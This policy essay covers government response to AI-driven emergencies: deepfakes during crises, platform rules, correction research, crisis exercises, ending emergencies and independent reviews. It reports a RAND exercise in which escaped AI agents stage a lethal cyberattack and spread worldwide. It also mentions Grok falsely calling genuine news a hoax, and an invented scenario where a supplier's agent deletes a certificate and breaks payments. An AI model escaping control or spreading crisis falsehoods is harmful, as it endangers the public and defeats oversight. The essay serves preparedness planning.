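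Watermarks last longer because they are part of the picture. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in images and video that its AI tools produce. Journalists used it to identify an unlabelled Hurricane Melissa video with almost half a million views, according to EBU Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*. But a forger can choose a tool that adds no watermark. A watermark also doesn't prove that a video is deceptive. In the 2026 war, the Israeli prime minister's own account posted a video that combined real pictures with an AI-generated voice, so that he appeared to speak Farsi (EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*). Governments that want people to treat AI voices as suspicious should avoid using them in emergencies.

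The simplest way to protect the public is to have a place where people already know they can check whether a message is real. In 2026, a forged advisory in the name of Mississippi's governor announced restrictions on trail rides and bonfires. It had state seals, a fake signature and a QR code, according to Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026). State officials told people not to scan the code and to look at official channels. A forged notice can easily link to a forged website, so officials need to publicise the real address before a crisis, perhaps by having banks print it on every card.

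People can also check a message inside the app where they saw it. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send a suspicious link to a chatbot, which compares it with earlier fact-checks and can pass new cases to people. The service handled more than 230,000 submissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*. The chatbot would be slower with a forgery that nobody has checked yet.

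### What governments can ask of platforms and AI companies

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, lets the European Commission act in a crisis if a board of national regulators recommends it. The Commission can require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take measures against it and report back.

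The mechanism is poorly suited to the first hours of an emergency, because two bodies have to act before a platform must do anything, and the platform then has to make its assessment. It also covers only threats to public security or public health. The Act's preamble mentions wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. A failure of card payments would qualify only if officials could argue that it threatened public security.

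Article 48 may be more useful because it allows platforms and authorities to agree on voluntary protocols beforehand (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). A protocol could name a contact at each platform and reserve a prominent place for official information. In November 2025 the Commission said it would prepare a protocol for serious incidents, to help EU and national authorities coordinate faster (Jahangir, 2025, *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement*).

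Platforms can also stop paying for fakes. During the Iran war, X said it would suspend creators from its payment scheme for 90 days if they posted unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict, and permanently if they did it again (Particle News, *AI war fakes flood social platforms during Iran conflict*). X's head of product said 99% of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to earn money from the scheme.

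It is hard to tell how much money fake videos make. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher, told BBC Verify that X might pay $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, 20 million such views would earn $160 to $240. In *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, Chan and Sobhan (2025) report that another expert, Henry Ajder, thought a video with millions of views could earn a few thousand dollars across platforms. Even the lower figure may be worthwhile for someone who produces hundreds of videos automatically.

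Suspending payments is one of the better measures because it leaves the post online and gives people less reason to make the next one. But X's rule wouldn't cover a fake about a bank or a hurricane, and it doesn't deter governments, which have other motives. A broader rule could delay payment for any post about a declared emergency by a day or two, and honest eyewitnesses would still get their money.

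CETaS wants chatbots to warn people who ask about an unfolding event that the answers may be unreliable. This is sensible and easy to do, but people may soon stop reading a warning they see every day. A chatbot could do more if it declined to judge whether a new video is real, linked to the responsible authority's latest statement and said when it was published.

Platforms could also send a correction only to people who have watched a fake, so that the correction doesn't spread the false claim to everyone else. In 2020 Facebook began showing messages to users who had interacted with harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it later removed.

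### The free-speech objection

Governments sometimes make mistakes or lie in an emergency. Officials who can influence what platforms show could use that power to hide their own failures. When Iranian missiles and drones struck Dubai in 2026, some well-known Germans there said they had deleted posts because they weren't sure what they were allowed to publish. Many influencers posted nearly identical messages saying the city was safe, and people abroad couldn't tell whether the influencers believed it.

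The European mechanism drew a similar objection in April 2022, when the Commission proposed it late in the negotiations. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that it would allow "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression" for millions of people. The final text is narrower. The national regulators must first recommend action, the measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the Commission must publish its decision. Each decision lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it. The platform chooses which measures to take, so the Commission can't order it to delete a particular post.

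These safeguards answer much of the objection, but platforms may still remove too much in order to please a regulator. People whose posts are removed would have to complain to the platform, because no official ordered the removal. The Oversight Board takes a reasonable middle position. It holds that misleading AI content isn't in itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech, and it wanted Meta to label the fake war video in its case rather than remove it.

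A forged message from an official is easier to deal with than a false opinion. Someone who posts "I think my bank is about to fail" may be mistaken but has a right to say it. A fake video of a central banker giving an invented instruction interferes with the banker's own ability to speak to the public. The central bank can quickly establish that it never made the video, so the platform doesn't have to judge whether the banks are sound. Emergency requests to platforms should start with this kind of impersonation, and the platforms should publish every request afterwards.

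### Warning in advance or correcting afterwards

Officials can warn people about a likely fake before they see it, which researchers call *prebunking*, or correct it afterwards. Prebunking is appealing because a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the fake.

In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues published experiments on short videos that explain common manipulation tricks, such as emotional language and false choices. People who saw the videos as YouTube advertisements became about 5% better on average at recognising a trick within the next day. The effect is small, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply.

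In 2021, Nadia Brashier and colleagues compared the timing of fact-checks. They showed 2,683 people true and false headlines. Some people also saw a "true" or "false" tag before, during or after each headline. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags. Tags shown before the headlines reduced mistakes by 5.7%, tags shown during them by 8.6% and tags shown after them by 25.3%.

These results support correcting a false claim when officials know exactly which claim is false and can reach the people who saw it. Neither condition is certain in a crisis. A correction the next day also does little for someone who has already emptied a bank account, and the headlines gave nobody a reason to act quickly.

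Corrections don't fully undo the effect of a convincing fake video. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol showed people a forged video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many viewers were still influenced by the confession after being explicitly warned that the video was fake, including people who believed the warning.

Corrections worked best in long conversations. Stockwell notes that in tests with about 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory, talking to a chatbot called DebunkBot reduced their belief in the theory by 20%, and some of the effect lasted two months. The chatbot could draw on years of published evidence about each theory, but it would have much less evidence about a bank failure that started that morning.

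Advance warnings work best if they are specific. John Ternovski and colleagues found in 2022 that general warnings about deepfakes didn't help people spot them and made people more likely to disbelieve real videos. A central bank would do better to tell people, well before any crisis, that it will never ask them to withdraw or move their money. They could then recognize any message that does so as fake, without doubting every video. Officials should still prepare a correction, because some forgeries won't ask people to withdraw or move money.

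### When people dismiss true evidence

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can call a true recording fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested it on more than 15,000 American adults in studies published in 2024. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched it on video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became common, so video evidence may be less effective against such denials now.

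People also reject genuine images without a politician prompting them. In the first days of the Iran war, air strikes hit a school in the city of Minab and killed at least 168 people. Social media users claimed that a genuine photograph of the destruction came from an attack in Kabul in 2021. The chatbot Grok repeated the claim for hours and called the news reports a hoax, according to EBU Spotlight. During Hurricane Melissa, some viewers doubted real footage from the US Air Force's "Hurricane Hunters" (The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates*).

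When a fake depicts a real event, people who learn that it is fake may wrongly conclude that the event never happened. In June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin prison in Tehran. Analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated. The strike had happened, but the video made it look much more precise than it was. A correction should therefore state what did happen as well as what the fake got wrong.

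In an AI emergency, leaked logs or recordings from the company involved would be the easiest evidence to dismiss. The company could call them forgeries, and outsiders would have no easy way to check. An order in the first hours to preserve records would also help, because investigators could later compare the leak with the originals.

### The payments scenario: hour 3

In the invented example, the forged video appears at hour 3, which is 1 pm in Britain. In it, the central bank's governor seems to say that an AI system is deleting account balances and that people should withdraw their savings before 5 pm. The claim is believable because cards have been down for three hours and no official has explained why.

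The press office has to decide whether to deny the rumour. Suppose 2,000 people have watched the video and a public denial would reach 4 million. For each person who has already seen the rumour, the denial would introduce it to about 2,000 more. The staff choose to say nothing for now. They could do better by announcing, without mentioning the video, that there is no sign of any change to balances and that cash machines are working.

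They also report the video through the platform's ordinary complaints form, because nobody knows whom to call. Suppose the number of viewers doubles every half hour and reaches 128,000 by hour 6. If the platform had stopped recommending the video at hour 3.5, and the number had then doubled only every hour, it would have reached about 22,600 by then.

If 5% of 128,000 viewers each withdrew £400, the total would be £2.56 million. That is trivial for the banks, but it would empty about 51 cash machines holding £50,000 each, compared with about 9 if the platform had acted early. People would then share genuine photographs of empty machines.

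The first official statement, at 4 pm, does not mention the video. By then a denial would introduce the rumour to only about 30 people for each person who had seen it, and many of those people would soon hear it anyway. At 4:10 pm the central bank adds this:

| Part | Addition, 4:10 pm |
|---|---|
| What is true | We have found no sign that anyone's balance has changed. Most cash machines are working. |
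| What is false | A video in which the governor tells people to withdraw their savings is a forgery. The governor has not recorded any video today. |
| Where to check | Every statement about this failure is on our website. Type the address printed on the back of your card. The deputy governor will read the next statement live on the radio at 5 pm. |

The addition doesn't include a picture from the video, because people might share the picture without the words. The central bank sends a signed copy to broadcasters, and the banks show the text in their apps and give it to branch staff. Officials decide against a phone alert because Britain reserves these for danger to life, and one would frighten many people who have never heard of the video.

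The platform answers at 4:30 pm and stops recommending the video. Its emergency team points out that it has had a direct phone number for central banks for two years, but nobody at the bank has ever called it.

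## Rehearsing the response and ending an emergency

In the invented payments scenario, one practice attempt to reach the platform would have turned up the phone number the central bank needed. Officials hold exercises to find such gaps before a real emergency. They can talk through an emergency, test their contact lines or simulate the whole response.

| Exercise | What people do | Cost | What it misses |
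|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Sit in a room and discuss an invented crisis | A few hours for a dozen people, plus the work of writing the scenario | Whether the phones work and how long each step takes |
| Contact test | Send a real message to each duty office and time the replies | A few minutes per office | Whether the person who replies can decide anything |
| Full simulation | Respond from their own offices, over real channels, for a day or more | A year or more of preparation | Any crisis unlike the one in the script |

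The IAEA, which runs the international nuclear alert system, has a similar series of exercises of increasing difficulty, called ConvEx. In the simplest, ConvEx-1, each country's contact point must answer an alert within a set time, at any hour, and the IAEA confirms the country's registered contact details. ConvEx-2 drills one part of the system, and ConvEx-3 is a full simulation.

Contact tests need to be frequent. If each of the 14 governments in the payments scenario has a 90% chance of answering an urgent message, the chance that all 14 answer is about 23% (0.9^14). A few successful tests don't prove much, since an office that misses 22% of calls still has about a 5% chance of answering 12 monthly tests in a row. If an office answers every weekly test for a year, its failure rate is probably below 6%.

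### AI crisis exercises since 2024

The US cyber agency, CISA, held two AI tabletop exercises in 2024. The first lasted four hours and involved more than 50 specialists from government and industry. The second had about 150 participants and simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. CISA drew on both to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents.

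The research organisation RAND has published more about what its players did. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a "Day After" exercise that RAND began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

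In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for Chinese military action around Taiwan. If an AI agent had escaped, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, but they found a few steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

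Every group also wanted to shut down selected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. All four groups asked for a back channel to China, which the two governments have since agreed to set up. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

Finding the cause of the emergency was the hardest problem, and the exercise made it too easy because the organisers revealed the cause halfway through. Real officials might wait months to learn it. All the players also represented one government, so nobody had to persuade a foreign minister or a company's lawyers.

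RAND has used the same format for other crises. Players in a scenario called Viral Uplift proposed better biological surveillance and early warning (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). In Canada, the think tank CIGI and the department that supports the prime minister held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* uses the exercise to explore possible futures, so the exercise is closer to long-range planning than to a drill.

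The real exercise most like the payments scenario ended on 18 May 2026. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities from the G7 responded to a simulated cyberattack on all seven countries. According to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026), they tested improvements identified in earlier exercises and will hold such simulations more often. The release doesn't report response times or failures, so outsiders can't judge from it how well the participants did.

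*AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed in Bangkok in October to rehearse AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial system. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) notes that the planned scenarios resemble catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. But a supplier's AI agent could break a payment system by mistake, and officials who had practised only for attacks might waste hours looking for an attacker. At least one drill should therefore start with an accidental failure.

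National AI institutes have held joint exercises too, but mainly to compare methods of testing models. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. A more useful drill for governments would have a regulator phone a company at night and ask it to suspend one customer's agent.

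### What the nuclear exercises found

In June 2025, more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations spent 36 hours responding to an imaginary accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant. The IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) describes teams from seven countries practising radiation measurements from the air and on the ground.

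A smaller drill that February focused on public communication. Organisers filled a simulated social network with misleading radiation readings, claims of a cover-up and false pictures. Over eight hours, participants from 28 countries published more than 90 press statements, according to the IAEA's *Countering Nuclear Misinformation and Maintaining Public Trust*.

These exercises take a lot of work. The IAEA invites countries to host a full simulation at least 18 months ahead, and the host must assign at least one person to it for a year. Afterwards, participants get an evaluation that includes their failures. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) International Emergency Response Exercise* (2014), which evaluates a simulation in Morocco, found that countries shared information and coordinated public statements better than in the exercises of 2005 and 2008. But with few exceptions they didn't consult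 each other about protective measures, and neighbours had made little or no progress in doing so.

The IAEA could see that this problem persisted only because it repeated the exercises. In 2025 Bulgaria and Moldova did coordinate their protective measures, which suggests progress, but the IAEA had not yet compiled participants' feedback when it reported this.

The 2014 evaluation also recommends that exercises include actual decision-makers and use the real emergency channels, which otherwise go untested. Turkey went further in the Morocco exercise by contacting its foreign ministry and its embassy there without telling them about the exercise beforehand.

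### An exercise plan for the payments scenario

The three governments in the payments scenario could rehearse over six months. In the first month, the organisers would send a test message to every contact at an inconvenient time, such as 3 am on a Sunday. In the third month, officials and the supplier's staff would spend two hours discussing who may order the agent to be disconnected. In the sixth month, they would simulate the first eight hours of the emergency from their own offices, with a forged video circulating and the ordinary phones off for an hour. The organisers could toss a coin to decide whether the agent was responsible, so that players couldn't guess the answer from the purpose of the exercise.

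The pass marks below are suggestions, and the last column shows how the officials in the invented example would have scored.

| Task | Pass | Result in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the duty officer in each government whose approval is needed | 15 minutes | About 2 hours 40 minutes for the slower finance ministry |
| Lock the suspect agent out of affected banks | 60 minutes after the alarm | Within 40 minutes |
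| Publish a first statement | 60 minutes after cards fail | 6 hours |
| Reach the platform's emergency team about the forged video | 15 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Keep agencies' statements consistent | No contradiction about the cause or what people should do | None, because the central banks used one text |

To test consistency, the organisers should give two agencies slightly different facts and see whether they compare them before publishing their statements. Someone outside both agencies should then check the statements for contradictions.

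Officials can improve a slow response time with practice. Other failures in an exercise would show that the plan wouldn't work in a real emergency. A listed contact might have retired last year, or an officer might answer within two minutes but be unable to name anyone with the authority to act. The night shift might not know how to use the backup radio. Organisers might have to invent a legal power for the players to keep the exercise going. If the same failure appears in two exercises in a row, nobody has acted on the first report.

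### Whether exercises reveal only what their designers imagined

Exercises can prepare people for the wrong emergency. In October 2016, about 950 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Designers of AI exercises have even less experience to draw on, and an AI agent might fail in a way that none of them has considered.

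But the exercise's designers were not the only ones at fault, because many of Cygnus's recommendations had not been fully carried out when COVID-19 arrived. Cygnus had raised doubts about whether social care could cope with patients moved out of hospitals, which became a serious problem during the pandemic. Similarly, testing whether a ministry answers its phone at night is useful whatever the cause of the next emergency.

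Running an exercise several times can also reveal problems that one group misses. Only one of RAND's four groups pointed out that a rogue agent would probably have compromised ordinary communications. If one group in four notices a problem, the chance of missing it is 75% with a single run and 32% with four. Inviting people from outside the field to write some of the exercise's surprises would also help.

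Girven, a co-author of RAND reports on these exercises, compares them to the feedback any control system needs. The comparison holds for officials, who learn how their own plans perform. But the organisers invent the agent's behaviour, so an exercise can't reveal how a real agent would act. Engineers have to study that separately, by testing real models in isolation.

### Who ends an emergency, and on what evidence

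People will blame whoever ends an emergency if the problem returns, so officials have a reason to wait too long. At WHO, the Director-General ends a health emergency after hearing from the emergency committee, and an affected country can propose ending it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023, more than three years after declaring it.

The body that declared an AI emergency should also be able to end it, and any affected government should be able to request a decision on whether to do so. Officials would need evidence that services work without special measures, that engineers can explain or reproduce the failure, and that no copy of the faulty system is still running. The last is the hardest to prove because nobody can search every computer, so officials may have to settle for a period of monitoring and a plan for restarting the response.

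Governments should also lift measures one at a time. Japan's declaration of a nuclear emergency in March 2011 was still in force more than ten years later, long after the worst releases had ended, partly because other measures depended on it. After an AI emergency, a company could restore a repaired model within days, while an order to keep its logs might have to last a year.

### How long special powers last

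WHO's temporary recommendations last three months at a time, but an American national emergency lasts a year. The president can renew it by notifying Congress and publishing a notice. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 largely to stop emergencies from lasting for decades. The original Act let Congress end one without the president's agreement, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 undermined that power. Since then, Congress has needed either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

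An emergency with a short time limit can still last for years if it keeps being renewed. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and extended it for more than a decade because the virus was still spreading, but the Director-General had to consult outside experts every few months and publish their reasoning. In the United States, the president benefits from the emergency powers and also decides whether to keep them. Britain has a stronger check, because emergency regulations lapse after 30 days and Parliament has to approve any new ones ministers make too.

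Even 30 days seems too long for a complete shutdown of an AI model, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model. A better rule would end the order after 72 hours unless a court or a second agency renewed it based on new evidence. Engineers would have to stop their work to prepare evidence for each renewal, so later renewals could last longer, perhaps two weeks each.

### How an independent review could get the evidence

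Somebody other than the company and the officials who managed the emergency should investigate it afterwards. For cybersecurity, the United States had the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email in 2023. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key, and corrected it only after the board questioned it repeatedly. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and in January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another set of break-ins.

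An AI review body would need the legal power to demand records and interview staff, and its members would need protection from dismissal by ministers during an investigation. On the first day, the company should give the reviewers a digital fingerprint of its logs, which would expose any later change without revealing the contents. To protect trade secrets, the reviewers could study the model on the company's premises and publish their conclusions without the weights or the details of an attack.

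In air accident investigations, the country where the aircraft crashed normally leads, and the countries that designed and built it can take part. The same rule for AI would let affected countries lead without excluding the developer's government. Under American law, nobody can use the accident board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes. With a similar rule for AI, victims would still need another way to get compensation.

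Intelligence services are harder to investigate. After the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, a British public inquiry questioned MI5 officers in closed hearings and published a summary of what it could safely reveal. It concluded that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to act. A review of an AI emergency could use the same method within one country, with reviewers who have security clearance.

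Foreign reviewers could not force MI5 or its counterparts to answer questions, so each government could have its own security-cleared reviewers answer a few agreed ones, such as whether its intelligence services had operated or modified the agent. A government could still lie, so the final report should state which answers other countries had been able to check.

### The payments scenario: standing down

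In the invented example, engineers find the cause at hour 10. The supplier's agent had deleted a security certificate that it mistook for a duplicate, and a network shared by banks in all three countries stopped accepting payments. Nobody had attacked the network. The forger and the caller from the ministry's number had taken advantage of the confusion, and the police investigate both. The engineers restore the certificate, and cards work again by hour 12.

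The central banks wait for one day of normal payments, then end the alarm at hour 36. Nobody declared an international emergency, so no declaration will expire, and other countries could easily leave the agent locked out for months. The duty officer sends all eleven a signed message explaining what caused the alarm and confirming that it has ended.

The lockout in the first three countries continues because the supplier still has to prove that it has repaired the agent. A day without incidents is little evidence of a repair while the agent has no access to the banks, so engineers test it on a copy of the payment system. They estimate a 10% chance that the fault remains. If it does, each day of testing has a 50% chance of finding it. Another day without the agent costs 2 million, and a second failure would cost 100 million.

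The first day of testing has an expected value of 0.10 × 0.50 × 100 million, or 5 million. If it finds nothing, the chance of a remaining fault falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, so a second day is worth about 2.6 million. If that day also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.7%, and a third day would be worth about 1.4 million, less than it costs. Testing finds nothing on either day, and the banks reconnect the agent without permission to delete certificates.

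The supplier keeps its logs for the independent review, and the ministry doesn't use its old phone system until the cyber agency has checked it. The duty officer adds the platform and both finance ministries to the contact list and schedules the first test call for 3 am on a Sunday.
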